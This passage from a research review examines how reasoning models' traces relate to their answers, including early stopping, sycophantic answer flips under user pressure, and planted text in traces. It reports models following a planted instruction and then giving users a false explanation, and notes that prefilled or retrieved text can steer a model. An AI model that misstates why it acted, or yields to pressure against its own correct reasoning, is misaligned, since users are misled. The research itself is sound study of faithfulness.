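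Complete changes of approach have a worse record. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) analysed more than a million traces from small Qwen2.5 and Llama models at different stages of training to find out whether a sudden "Aha!" in the middle of a trace reflects real insight. GPT-4o labelled a trace as containing a shift if it included both a cue such as "wait" and an actual change of strategy. Only 6.3% of traces did.

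For the smallest model, mathematics traces with a shift were correct 14.4% of the time, compared with 32.7% for those without. Much of that gap arises because shifts are more common on harder problems. When d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro compared traces on the same problem, those with a shift were still 8 percentage points less likely to be correct. A model may change approach because its first attempt is going badly, so the shift itself may not be what lowers accuracy.

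They then asked each question again with a cue such as "Wait, we need to reconsider". Accuracy on the mathematics problems rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. The prompt turned 50,574 wrong answers into right ones and 23,500 right answers into wrong ones. The model corrected about 23% of the answers it had first got wrong and changed about 23% of its right answers to wrong ones. Accuracy rose because there were twice as many wrong answers as right ones to begin with. On a test where the model was usually right, the same rates would lower accuracy.

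Reconsideration might be more selective if it followed a real failed check. In *Catch It Where It Happens* (2026), a checker tested intermediate claims, such as equations, while the model was still reasoning. Among wrong answers whose traces contained a detected violation, 21–51% became correct when the system intervened. A failed check can change the final answer, but in most settings the model didn't fix more than half of its errors.

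Training can also change how a model reconsiders. Lee, Dai and colleagues rewarded the parts of a trace that led to a correct stated answer and penalised the parts that led away from one. Adding this to an existing training method raised a 4-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on four mathematics tests from 58.1% to 59.5%, although accuracy on AIME 2025 fell by 2.8 points. Traces stayed the same length, but statements announcing a change of approach became 41% less common, and remarks that something was contradictory became 13% more common.

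### Do activations show that an answer is correct?

A model can favour its best-checked answer only if it keeps some record of how well the check went. Probes suggest that its activations contain relevant information. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) summarises earlier work in which probes could detect whether an intermediate answer was correct, or identify the correct answer while the model was writing a wrong one.

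Researchers often score such probes by AUROC, the probability that the probe rates a random correct trace above a random wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. In a test on just 89 traces from Qwen2.5-3B, *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports 0.787 for a probe that read only the first step and 0.800 for one that read the end.

A first step usually contains no candidate to judge, so that probe may mostly have detected hard questions. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) supports this suspicion. Early in the reasoning, activations added little to predictions of correctness across questions once the predictor was also given each question's difficulty. But even before the model had stated an answer, they still separated correct from incorrect attempts at the same question, which difficulty can't explain.

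Models don't seem to make full use of this information. In *Hidden Error Awareness*, they went on to write several wrong steps after the probe could already predict failure. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) tested two models more directly by copying the activations of single tokens from a trace into a run where the model answered the same question immediately. This could produce the correct answer even when the original trace had ended on a wrong one. However, a long trace contains many tokens to try, and an experimenter who knows the answer can tell which attempts succeeded, while the model could not.

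The Gemma experiment tested whether an outside system could use the signal instead. The author trained probes to recognise when the model's current answer was correct but its final answer would be wrong, and stopped the trace when the probes detected this. On the questions where the model had lost a correct answer, this raised accuracy by at most 5.2%. Only 8% of the training examples were of the kind the probes had to detect, so a better probe might do more. So far, showing that activations contain some information about correctness has been easier than using it to recover correct answers.

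### Early stopping as a practical test

If traces usually contain the right answer well before they end, stopping them early should save tokens with little loss of accuracy. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* reports that 41–52% of tokens came after the forced answer first matched the final one, which suggests the savings could be large.

But the model can change its answer after the first match, so that match doesn't show that it has committed. The forced answers for the remainder example were 7, 11, 12, 12, 7, 7. If the final answer is 7, the first match comes before the model has written anything, and the whole trace counts as surplus, including the switch to 11 and 12 and the return to 7. Finding the first match also requires the final answer, which a system doesn't have while the trace is still running.

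A working system must rely on other signals. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* tested two common stopping rules on five models and five benchmarks. The confidence rule stops when the model's confidence in its forced answer exceeds 0.95, and the agreement rule stops when three forced answers in a row agree. On average, the answer at the first stopping point was wrong 44% of the time under the confidence rule, and the model would have corrected 42% of those wrong answers if it had continued. Under the agreement rule, 64% were wrong and the model would have corrected 55% of them. Multiplying these averages suggests that roughly one stop in five under the confidence rule, and one in three under the agreement rule, would have replaced a correct final answer with a wrong one.

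The paper's method waits until a reasoning step mostly repeats the previous one, and only then tests whether the forced answer is stable and high-confidence. It saved 26% of tokens on average without lowering accuracy, well short of the 41–52% that could have been saved with hindsight. On Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, a simpler method that relied on agreement alone saved 91% of tokens but cut average accuracy from 81.7% to 23.2%.

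Early stopping doesn't reliably protect correct answers either. Caldarella and colleagues stopped their image models once the forced answer had stayed the same for five steps. This cut trace length by about half, but the share of traces that reached a correct answer and ended on a wrong one rose from 10.1% to 18.4%, and accuracy fell from 66.5% to 64.3%. Some models switch away from the correct answer and later return to it, and stopping early can prevent them from returning.

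In *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026) measured accuracy when reasoning was stopped at fixed lengths. Qwen3-14B answered 50.4% of their MMLU-Pro questions correctly with no reasoning, 60.0% when stopped after 512 tokens, 70.8% after 2,048, 76.6% after 8,192, and 76.8% with its full traces. On average, continued reasoning corrected more answers than it made wrong, but accuracy barely rose after 8,192 tokens.

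They also compared effort settings of the gpt-oss models at equal lengths. When a low- or medium-effort trace finished, they cut a high-effort trace on the same question at the same number of tokens. The finished traces' answers were 14.5 to 26.3 points more accurate than those from the cut traces. At 512 tokens, most of the advantage came from lower-effort runs that had already finished. Where both were still reasoning, the differences were smaller and mixed. High effort could still be more accurate once its traces finished, so many of its unfinished traces had not yet reached their final answers.

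An instruction can make some answers available earlier. When Carlon and colleagues told Qwen3-14B to reason concisely and prioritise an early usable answer, its accuracy at 512 tokens rose from 59.7% to 63.5%. Some of the gain came from traces finishing sooner, but accuracy also rose by 2.7 points among pairs in which neither trace had finished. By 2,048 tokens, the benefit was uncertain. Wrong early answers often had high probabilities too, which helps explain why a confidence threshold stops so many traces too soon.

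## Why do some final answers contradict the trace's own conclusion?

A model can finish its reasoning on the correct answer and then reply with a wrong one. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* gives an example from Qwen3-32B. The model was asked where tonsillar tissue is commonly found, and it correctly chose option C. When the user asked, "Are you sure?", the model went through the options again in a new trace that ended "The answer is C." but then replied with D. The last-candidate and best-checked rules both predict C, so neither explains the reply.

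Such mismatches have three main explanations. The model may keep reasoning in the answer stage and change its answer. Something else in its input, such as a user's doubts, may outweigh the trace. Training may also never have rewarded the model for making its reply agree with its trace. These explanations can hold together, since training that ignores agreement leaves room for the other two causes. Some mismatches may also be simple slips. *TrAC* (2026) gives an invented example in which the trace gets from x − 2 = 8 to the solution, 10, but the reply gives the intermediate value, 8.

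### Reasoning that continues in the reply

Xiong, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models*, tested six open models on GPQA Diamond and 88 factual questions from MMLU. Four models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, were trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. The other two, QwQ-32B and Skywork-OR1-32B, were trained with reinforcement learning. The researchers tested all six on the same traces, written by DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, and then tested each model on its own traces. The figures below are for the shared traces.

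Their first experiment tested whether a trace's conclusion follows from its steps. They inserted a false step that either moved every answer option to a different letter or altered the option chosen in the trace so that it was no longer correct. In one version, the step looked like ordinary forward reasoning and began "Let me check the options again". In the other, it looked like backtracking and included the words "a reliable external correction has just come in". They placed the step near the beginning, middle or end of the trace, and the model then continued reasoning.

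Xiong and colleagues counted an outcome as faithful if the model either openly rejected the false step and kept its original conclusion, or accepted the step and changed its conclusion to match. For example, if the trace had supported option B and the false step moved B's text to option A, a model that accepted the step should conclude A.

By this measure, the models were faithful in 46–58% of cases on GPQA and 49–68% on MMLU. Larger models were generally more faithful. The rate was higher for backtracking steps than for forward steps in 21 of 24 comparisons. For example, with relabelled options on GPQA, QwQ's rate was 40.4% after forward steps and 68.8% after backtracking steps. Xiong and colleagues suggest that backtracking prompts the model to re-evaluate its reasoning. But the backtracking text also claimed to draw on a reliable outside source, which may have affected the answers more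 than the backtracking did.

When a model accepted a false step, its conclusion was more likely to change as expected if the step came early, and when it openly rejected one, it was more likely to return to its original conclusion if the step came late. Some traces fit neither pattern. In one, QwQ kept using the old labels without mentioning the new ones. In another, it rejected an altered option but changed its conclusion anyway. The written steps can therefore be a poor guide to the trace's conclusion, even before the reply begins.

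The second experiment tested whether the reply follows that conclusion. The researchers added a wrong conclusion to the end of each trace. One version was a bare statement that a wrong option was the most appropriate answer. For the other, GPT-4o-mini wrote a plausible argument leading to the wrong option. The model then answered in one of two ways. In standard answering, it could write an explanation before giving its answer. In immediate answering, it had to answer at once. Xiong and colleagues call the trace a "draft" and use two measures:

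- Draft reliance is the share of cases in which the standard and immediate answers are the same.
- Draft-answer consistency is the share of cases in which the answer matches the conclusion at the end of the edited trace.

The table gives both for GPQA. Draft reliance is an average over the bare and argued conclusions.

| Model | Draft reliance | Consistency, bare conclusion: standard | Bare: immediate | Consistency, argued conclusion: standard | Argued: immediate |
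|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-distilled 7B | 48.7% | 23.1% | 76.8% | 19.7% | 39.1% |
| R1-distilled 8B | 68.2% | 41.5% | 71.9% | 27.2% | 33.5% |
| R1-distilled 14B | 71.2% | 24.3% | 46.7% | 54.3% | 60.2% |
| R1-distilled 32B | 67.1% | 17.4% | 40.5% | 42.8% | 62.6% |
| QwQ-32B | 83.8% | 17.3% | 11.7% | 21.5% | 27.7% |
| Skywork-OR1-32B | 66.8% | 14.5% | 23.6% | 28.1% | 53.6% |

For every model except QwQ, letting the model explain first changed the answer in about 30–50% of cases. The 7-billion-parameter model repeated a bare wrong conclusion 76.8% of the time when it had to answer immediately, but 23.1% of the time when it could write an explanation first. Both conditions used the same traces, so this is good evidence that text written in the answer stage can change the answer.

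For example, one MMLU question asked for a percentage of people from Tunisia, and the edited trace ended by choosing B, 39%. QwQ gave B when it had to answer immediately. When it could explain first, it wrote that figures of 39% or higher didn't fit the data for Tunisia, and chose A, 24%.

But further reasoning can't explain most of QwQ's mismatches on GPQA. Its answer was usually the same with or without an explanation, and it adopted the bare wrong conclusion in only 11.7% of immediate answers. It must have had some other basis for its answer before it wrote any explanation, possibly the earlier reasoning in the trace, which supported a different option, or its own knowledge. QwQ's replies on GPQA averaged 1,104 tokens, versus 214 for the 14-billion-parameter distilled model, so a long reply doesn't necessarily change the answer.

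On the easier MMLU questions, the two largest distilled models replied in about 14 to 21 tokens on average, which left little room for more reasoning. Their draft reliance was above 93%. Immediate answering raised consistency in six of the twelve comparisons on these questions and lowered it in the other six.

In this experiment, a mismatch was often the better outcome. The edited traces argued for one option and then ended on a wrong one, so a model that ignored the ending might well have answered correctly. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that mismatches can improve accuracy when a trace contains a correct conclusion but ends on an incorrect one. Their low consistency figures therefore don't measure how often models abandon a sound conclusion of their own.

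### Pressure from the user

In experiments by Li and colleagues, the final answer sometimes followed documents instead of the finished trace, especially when the model answered in a separate call. A user's objections might have the same effect.

In *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, Li, Krishnan and Padman tested this in nine-round conversations. The main question set was MT-Consistency, which has 700 general-knowledge questions with four options each. The model answered the question in the first round. In each of the next eight, the user challenged the answer and repeated the question without offering new evidence. The challenges came in random order and included "Are you sure?", an insult, appeals to expertise and to majority opinion, and two messages that named a wrong answer. The earlier conversation stayed in the model's input.

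A separate judge, also Qwen3-32B, read each trace without seeing the question or the correct answer. It named the option the trace concluded on, or reported no clear conclusion. The researchers then found the first round in which the reply changed from right to wrong and checked whether the trace in that round still supported the right answer.

The first two rows of the table give their results for Qwen3-32B, and the last two follow from multiplying them.

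| MT-Consistency | Thinking on | Thinking off |
|---|---|---|
| Questions on which the reply flipped to a wrong answer | 12.0% | 30.1% |
| Share of first flips in which the trace was still right | 50.7% | 12.8% |
| First flips with a right trace, per 100 questions | 6.1 | 3.9 |
| Other first flips, per 100 questions | 5.9 | 26.2 |

Li, Krishnan and Padman argue from the 50.7% and 12.8% that reasoning creates the gap between trace and reply. The last two rows suggest a more modest effect. Turning thinking on removed about 20 of every 26 flips in which the trace didn't support the right answer. Flips in which it did rose only from about 4 to 6 per 100 questions, based on roughly 23 and 34 cases. The share rose so sharply mainly because the model gave in much less often overall. For MMLU-Pro, a harder set with up to ten options, the same calculation gives about 5 flips with a right trace per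 100 questions with thinking off and 9 with it on.

The two conditions may also not be fully comparable. With thinking off, there is no separate thinking block, so the judge presumably had to read any working in the reply itself. A conclusion and an answer are less likely to differ when they appear in the same passage.

The shares also depend on the details of the test. In another set of runs, the challenges came in a fixed order and a different judge read the traces. In those runs, Qwen3-32B's share was 69% with thinking on and 23% with thinking off. Thinking raised the share at all five model sizes tested, by 14 to 67 percentage points.

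Evidence from other models is thin because they seldom flipped. The trace was still right in 85.7% of gpt-oss-20b's 14 flips on MT-Consistency and 52.9% of its 17 flips on MMLU-Pro. For Gemma-4-31B-it, the figures were 19.0% of 21 flips and 22.2% of nine. The researchers had turned off Gemma's thinking mode and asked it to reason in the reply, so its low figures could reflect either the model or this setup. They treat the results from both models as supporting evidence only.

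All these results depend on the judge reading the trace's conclusion correctly. To check this, the researchers had GPT-4o read 100 of the traces that the first judge had marked correct even though the reply was wrong. GPT-4o named the same option for 86, found no clear conclusion in 13 and disagreed on one. But both judges saw only the first 6,000 characters of each trace, so they would have missed any later change in its conclusion. Such changes are a real possibility, because the researchers report that the user's wrong option often enters the trace late.

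### Where the wrong letter comes from

In the same study, the researchers tried to find where the reply departs from the trace. They put the opening words of an answer directly after the trace and read the model's probabilities for the option letters at the next token, a position they call the answer slot.

| Case | Number tested | Correct letter most probable | Average probability of correct letter |
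|---|---|---|---|
| Trace right, reply right | 200 | 98.0% | 0.96 |
| Trace right, reply wrong | 80 | 83.8% | 0.82 |
| Trace wrong, reply right | 197 | 1.5% | 0.05 |

In both kinds of mismatch, the model usually favoured the trace's conclusion at the answer slot but gave a different answer in its reply. Li, Krishnan and Padman conclude that something overrides the favoured letter between the slot and the reply, and suggest that the cause may be attention to the letter the user proposed. They found that the damage was concentrated in rounds where the user had named a wrong option, which suggests that the user's message played a part.

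The probabilities of each answer letter already reflect the model's attention to the user's message. Given the same preceding text, the final answer can differ from the most probable letter only because of random sampling.

Random sampling alone could explain some mismatches. If a reply sampled its letter from a distribution that gave the correct one a probability of 0.82, it would be wrong about one time in six. Since the researchers selected wrong replies, their selection would have included these sampling errors.

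Otherwise, the text before the letter must have differed. A reply might begin by addressing the user's doubts or explaining the options, and those words could make another letter more likely. Even the quoted reply in the tonsil example has a few words before the letter. The answer-slot test works much like the immediate answering used by Xiong and colleagues, who found that models often changed their answers when they could write an explanation first. The user's pressure might then prompt the further reasoning that changes the answer.

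The researchers repeated the test with four openings, including one the model had generated itself. The correct letter still came first in 84–91% of the cases with a right trace and a wrong reply, so the exact wording of the opening is unlikely to be the cause. This result would rule out the text between the trace and the letter as a cause only if the model's own opening included everything it wrote before its letter.

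### Rewriting the reply to match the trace

If the trace is right and the reply is wrong, an obvious repair is to make the reply follow the trace. Li, Krishnan and Padman tried this. Whenever the judge found a mismatch, they had the model rewrite its answer, anchored to the option the judge had read from the trace.

The repair lowered final accuracy by 2.6 percentage points on MT-Consistency and 1.7 points on MMLU-Pro. Where the system intervened, it corrected 13% of cases and harmed 56% on MT-Consistency, and corrected 19% and harmed 35% on MMLU-Pro. The repair also raised the rate at which answers flipped by 11.2 and 9.3 points, respectively. On school arithmetic, where mismatches were rare, accuracy barely changed.

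The researchers attribute these contradictions to what the traces contain. After several rounds of pressure, a trace contains both the correct option and the one the user suggested, so either can end up in a rewritten answer.

A simpler explanation also fits the figures. In many of the mismatches, the trace may have been wrong and the reply right, so changing the reply to match the trace would have lowered accuracy. If every harm came from turning a right answer into a wrong one, the original reply was correct in at least 56% of the MT-Consistency cases where the system intervened. A system that detects a mismatch still has to determine which of the two answers to use.

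### Training that never rewards agreement

DeepSeek-AI rewarded R1-Zero only for correct answers and format, and other training schemes are similar. *Enhancing the Code Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Consistency-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that CodeReasoner, a system for predicting a program's output, gives full reward to a trace that loses track of the program's variables, as long as the final prediction is correct.

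In *CORA*, Cao, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured what happens to mismatches during this kind of training. They trained four Qwen models that reason about images (2 to 7 billion parameters) on spatial questions, mathematics and visual puzzles. They sampled responses from early, middle and late in training, which gave about 719,000 usable pairs of trace and reply, and used GPT-5 to compare the trace with the reply in each pair.

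Mismatches persisted throughout training and often became more common. They were more frequent in mathematics and puzzles than in spatial questions. After training, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's mismatch rate ranged from 8.1% on a spatial test to 16.3% on a puzzle test. In one of its responses, the trace concludes that a trailer is closer to the camera than a traffic cone, but the final answer is the cone, which is correct.

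These rates include traces with no clear conclusion, so they overstate how often a reply contradicts its trace. The smallest model's rate was 100% on one puzzle test, probably because its traces contained too little to support any answer. How a study handles such traces can greatly change the result. *CORA* lists a 15.8% mismatch rate for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the MathVision test in one table, but the categories in another table add up to 60.7%.

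When trace and reply differed, the reply was correct more often than the trace's conclusion. On the puzzle test, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's reply was correct in 78% of mismatches, slightly above the 75% when the two agreed. If a model can find the answer better from the image than through its written reasoning, rewarding only the final answer would strengthen its tendency to ignore that reasoning.

*Answer-Consistent Chain-of-Thought Reinforcement Learning for Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports the opposite pattern in Video-R1-7B, a model that answers questions about videos. On one benchmark, 18.4% of its responses had a correct trace and a wrong reply, while 2.5% had a wrong trace and a correct reply. Rewarding correct replies does not encourage a model to abandon a correct conclusion, so something else must have produced these errors, though training may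 have failed to remove them.

Huang and colleagues also compared an image and video model before and after reinforcement learning. Agreement between trace and reply fell from 85.2% to 81.3% on a mathematics test and from 82.3% to 79.7% on a video test. Reinforcement learning seems to have made mismatches slightly more common, but most of them were already there.

Experiments on text-only models also link reinforcement learning to lower consistency, but they rely on planted reasoning. Xiong and colleagues tested the 32-billion-parameter distilled model and Skywork-OR1-32B, a version of it with added reinforcement learning. Average draft-answer consistency was 40.8% for the original and 29.9% for Skywork on GPQA, and 81.8% and 49.6% on MMLU. *RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) began models' thinking blocks with flawed arguments and scored whether the later reasoning and reply formed a coherent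 response. Adding reinforcement learning to a fine-tuned model lowered the score from 60.1% to 46.3% in one model family and from 61.4% to 50.9% in another. But in the first family, a model trained with reinforcement learning alone scored 58.7%, close to the base model's 59.3%. The combination of training methods, or the details of the training, may therefore matter more than reinforcement learning itself.

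Han and colleagues found relatively few inconsistencies without the planted arguments. (The next section covers planted text, including false statements about images that can also cause mismatches.) A drop in either study could partly mean the trained models had become better at rejecting bad reasoning, though Han and colleagues accepted a changed answer if the model explained what was wrong.

### Adding a reward for agreement

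If the lack of a reward allows mismatches, adding one should reduce them. Cao and colleagues trained a small classifier to estimate the probability that a trace supports its reply, and used this probability as a second reward. Their training method has the model write several responses to each question, then strengthens those that score above the group's average. They calculated each response's advantage, the number that determines how strongly training favours it, from two separate comparisons:

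advantage = α × (task reward − group mean) / group standard deviation + β × (agreement reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

The formula normalises the task reward, which covers correctness and format, and the agreement reward separately, using each one's own mean and standard deviation. It then weights the task part by α and the agreement part by β. For mathematics and puzzles, Cao and colleagues used α = 1 and β = 0.5 with Qwen2.5-VL-7B. With these weights, a response one standard deviation above average on the task and one below average on agreement would score 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so training would still favour it.

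Compared with ordinary training, the method lowered the mismatch rate in 17 of 20 model-test combinations and raised accuracy in 15. Qwen2.5-VL-7B improved on both measures in all five tests. On one puzzle test, its mismatch rate fell from 16.3% to 3.4%, while its accuracy rose only from 76.1% to 76.6%. The smallest model did worse on both measures in two of its five tests.

Pushing harder for agreement worked less well. When the researchers added the two rewards together, mismatches on the spatial test fell to 1.2%, but accuracy was 76.1%, below the 77.8% from ordinary training. Using GPT-4o-mini instead of the classifier to judge agreement reduced mismatches from 7.4% to 6.0%. But accuracy fell from 78.2% to 75.3%, and in more responses the trace and the reply agreed on the wrong answer. A model can earn a reward for agreement by following bad reasoning more closely.

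Huang and colleagues tested agreement by keeping the model's trace, shuffling the answer options and asking the question again. On a video test, a model without reinforcement learning gave the same answer only 31.4% of the time. The researchers attribute this to traces that often ended with a letter, such as "(C)", which the model copied even when that letter now stood for a different option. When they rewarded answers that were correct both before and after the shuffle, the figure rose to 74.6%. Agreement between the original trace and reply also rose slightly above its level before reinforcement learning.

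### Mismatches across languages

Reported mismatch rates also vary by language. For *Beg to Differ*, researchers at Meta collected about 66,000 responses from six models to factual multiple-choice questions in six languages. They translated the reasoning into English where necessary and removed the final answer. A judge model, Llama-4-Scout, then chose the option that the remaining reasoning supported or marked the reasoning inconclusive. The researchers counted a response as a mismatch if the judge's choice differed from the model's answer or if the judge marked the reasoning inconclusive.

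| Qwen3-32B | English | Spanish | Hindi | Arabic | Ukrainian | Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking on | 0.9% | 1.7% | 3.2% | 3.2% | 2.4% | 8.5% |
| Thinking off | 2.2% | 2.3% | 4.4% | 4.0% | 2.3% | 9.8% |

All six models had at least about twice as many mismatches in the four languages with non-Latin scripts as in English and Spanish. Thinking reduced the mismatch rate for Qwen3-32B in every language except Ukrainian. This is further reason to doubt that thinking generally makes replies diverge from traces, at least when no user is pressing the model to change its answer.

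Mismatches were more common when the final answer was wrong. With thinking on, Qwen3-32B's mismatch rate was 3.4% for wrong answers and 0.6% for right ones in English, and 18.0% and 6.3% in Korean. Uncertainty could explain this, because an uncertain model is more likely both to write inconclusive reasoning and to guess wrong.

Measurement error may explain some of the difference between languages. The judge matched the human annotators' choice in only 15 of 24 cases. In one published example, the reasoning rejects option A and supports D, but the judge names A. The mismatch rates are so low that a few such errors per hundred responses would matter. Translation could also remove details that supported the answer. The researchers found errors in two of the 30 Spanish translations they checked, but Spanish was among the languages with the fewest mismatches, so this is weak evidence about Korean.

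## What happens when a misleading conclusion is planted in the trace?

A reply that contradicts its trace can be better than one that follows it, most clearly when someone else has planted a false conclusion in the trace. How often models reject planted text varies greatly between experiments. In one experiment, most models recovered from a planted wrong step almost every time. In another, models adopted a false sentence about a photograph nearly half the time, even though the photograph was in their input.

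### How foreign text enters a trace

A language model has no reliable record of who wrote the text in its input. If text from another source appears where the model's own reasoning normally goes, the model tends to continue from it as if it were its own. This can happen without any attack. A system may store a trace and reuse it after the facts have changed, as in the experiments by Li and colleagues. When several AI agents share a task, one agent's trace can become another's working notes. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* lists other sources of such text, including tool outputs, retrieved documents inserted mid-reasoning, and traces that people edit by hand. Some interfaces also allow prefilling, in which a developer writes the opening of a model's output and the model continues it.

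Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) note in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* that the interfaces of leading proprietary models don't support prefilling the trace. Outsiders therefore can't plant a conclusion there directly, though documents and tool outputs can still reach the model while it works.

### An altered digit in a correct calculation

In an early experiment, Cui, Hooi and colleagues (2025, *Process or Result?*) took correct reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1 and changed one or more digits in the result, leaving the earlier steps intact. They gave each problem and its altered trace to several models that could solve the problem unaided. They put the trace in the prompt, labelled as the model's "previous thought", so each model could still reason afresh before answering.

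One problem was 38,697,082 × 4,133,991. The correct product is 159,973,388,714,262, and the altered trace gave 159,973,389,714,262. DeepSeek-R1 redid the multiplication and correctly reached a running total of 159,973,350,017,180, with only 38,697,082 left to add. That addition gives the correct product, but the model wrote the incorrect product from the altered trace.

Cui and colleagues measure such failures with a compromising rate:

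compromising rate = D_T / (2 D_T − D_CPT)

D_T is the number of digits they changed, and D_CPT is the number of digits in the model's answer that match the altered digits. If they change one digit, the rate is 1 / (2 − 1) = 1 when the model adopts the change and 1 / (2 − 0) = 0.5 when it resists. A rate of 0.5 therefore means the model resisted completely, not that it adopted the change half the time. If a model's reasoning broke down so badly that D_CPT exceeded D_T, they set the rate to 2, so some averages reflect miscalculation as well as copying.

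The researchers also used six word problems with one altered digit each. DeepSeek-R1, Kimi k1.5 and Doubao averaged 1.00, OpenAI's o1 averaged 0.67, and o3-mini averaged 0.50. DeepSeek-R1 gave no final answer to some of the problems, so its average apparently covers fewer than six. These results show that the failure occurs, but six problems are too few to rank the models.

In longer arithmetic tests with one to six altered digits, models generally resisted the altered result better when more digits had changed. Cui and colleagues suggest that the size of the discrepancy may be what matters. In one response, the model identified a $3,000 difference between its own total and the supplied one, and kept its own. The altered traces also cut models' reasoning time, in some cases by more than 60%. The researchers think the models relied on the supplied result and checked it only superficially.

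The altered result might have been persuasive partly because the old trace appeared to check it. Models resisted the altered digits better when the researchers deleted either the passage that reconsidered the result or the one that verified it. But inserting irrelevant reasoning between the two passages also helped, so the appearance of checking can't be the whole explanation.

### An instruction at the start of the thinking block

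Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, planted an instruction instead of an answer. They wrote 50 questions that ask for a list of five, each with one item that models almost always included. For the greatest scientists of the twentieth century, that item was Einstein. At the start of the thinking block, they placed a first-person instruction to leave the item out, with either a plausible reason or an extreme one that expressed hatred of humans. The model then continued reasoning and wrote its list. Three models answered every question 100 times with each kind of instruction and 100 times without one, for a total of 45,000 samples.

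The researchers then asked the model why the item was missing. They counted an answer as naming the cause only if it gave the planted reason and presented it as the model's own.

| Model | Item included: no instruction | Extreme reason | Plausible reason | Named the cause: extreme reason | Plausible reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7% | 26.4% | 43.6% | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8% | 8.1% | 7.1% | 17.9% | 70.9% |
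| Qwen3-8B | 99.6% | 7.8% | 13.9% | 1.0% | 14.2% |

The instruction worked in most cases, and the models rarely named it as the cause, except for Qwen3-235B when the reason was plausible. They usually gave an unrelated explanation, such as that the list favoured a variety of fields. The rates for DeepSeek-R1 may be too low, because the researchers report asking a follow-up question about all 30,000 samples with an instruction, which would include lists that still contained the item.

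This result can fit the last-conclusion rule, even though text at the start of the trace changed the reply. An instruction to omit Einstein isn't a candidate answer, so it can't compete with the list the trace ends on, but it can change that list, as an early mistake can. In a published example about American presidents, DeepSeek-R1 repeated the instruction in its trace and then planned a list without Lincoln.

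The inclusion rates cover only the final lists, so they don't show whether the reply followed the instruction directly or copied a list from the trace that already obeyed it. To find out which, an experimenter could insert a complete list containing the forbidden item after the instruction, then close the thinking block. The last-conclusion rule predicts that the item would appear in the reply.

In the presidents example, DeepSeek-R1 left Lincoln out whether the instruction was in the thinking block, the user's message, or the system prompt, which holds a developer's standing instructions. When the instruction was in the user's message, the model attributed it to the user, including when asked about it. When it was in the thinking block, the model's reasoning treated the omission as its own decision, but the model gave the user a different explanation.

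### A wrong step in the model's own trace

Models did much better in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026), which disrupted traces the models had written themselves. The researchers tested nine open-weight models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on 600 mathematics, 231 science and 326 logic problems that all nine could solve. They cut each trace 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the way through, made one of seven edits, and sampled eight continuations. They counted a model as recovered if at least five of the eight reached the correct answer.

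Three edits were meant to mislead: a wrong next step, an invented mathematical fact, and the start of reasoning about an unrelated topic. Two added noise, either random characters or a Wikipedia paragraph. In the last two, which were meant to be harmless, another model either wrote a correct next step or paraphrased the whole trace up to the cut.

Most models recovered almost every time from nearly every edit. Early edits did more damage than late ones, and the smallest model recovered least reliably. Surprisingly, paraphrasing lowered accuracy most consistently, even though it was supposed to introduce no error.

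Von Recum and colleagues attribute this to a loss of doubt. They used a language model to identify sentences that questioned the earlier reasoning, which made up about 15% of sentences in undisturbed traces. The share rose sharply after most edits and returned to normal within about five sentences. After a paraphrase it was only about 8%, because the rewriting had removed phrases of doubt and the models continued in the same confident style. For several models, an early paraphrase also shortened the trace by around 60%. However, a judge model rated only 93% of a sample of mathematics paraphrases as equivalent to the originals, so missing content may account for some of the lost accuracy.

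Planting several wrong steps instead of one had little effect on the strongest models. On the logic problems, the researchers planted up to five wrong steps, with a paragraph of the model's own reasoning between them. QwQ-32B's accuracy was 99.8% after one wrong step and 99.1% after five. Accuracy fell from 94.2% to 84.9% for a 7-billion-parameter distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, and from 63.4% to 45.6% for the 1.5-billion-parameter version. The researchers generated a new wrong step each time rather than repeating one wrong answer, so this experiment doesn't test whether the most-repeated conclusion becomes the final answer.

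The experiment favoured recovery in several ways. The models could solve every problem, the reasoning before the edit came from a successful attempt, and a single wrong step usually isn't a complete answer. Some traces would also have stated the correct answer before a late edit. Even so, the reasoning after a wrong step made traces 9–32% longer than the originals for eight of the nine models.

### A false statement about an image

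A model may also fail to check a claim when the evidence against it is visible. Lyu, Shi and Wang (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Checking*, tested ten open-weight image-reasoning models on 3,000 questions about natural scenes, charts and mathematics problems shown as pictures. They began each thinking block with one false sentence about the image, such as one giving the wrong colour for a bathroom wall, and let the model continue.

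They counted only questions that the model answered correctly both without an added sentence and with a true one. A model recovered if its final answer was correct, and adopted the falsehood if it gave the answer the false sentence implied. In another test, they replaced the image with text containing the same information. The table gives averages over the ten models.

| Questions | Correct after a neutral sentence | Recovered from the false sentence | Adopted the false sentence | Recovered when the evidence was text |
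|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural scenes | 94.3% | 49.8% | 46.0% | 86% |
| Charts | 96.0% | 69.1% | 19.8% | 79% |
| Mathematics | 93.6% | 77.6% | 14.3% | 87% |

Uncertainty about the image doesn't explain the failures. Even on natural-scene questions that they had answered with a probability above 0.99, models recovered only 47.5% of the time. Models that adopted the falsehood kept attending to the relevant object but almost never questioned the claim in their reasoning.

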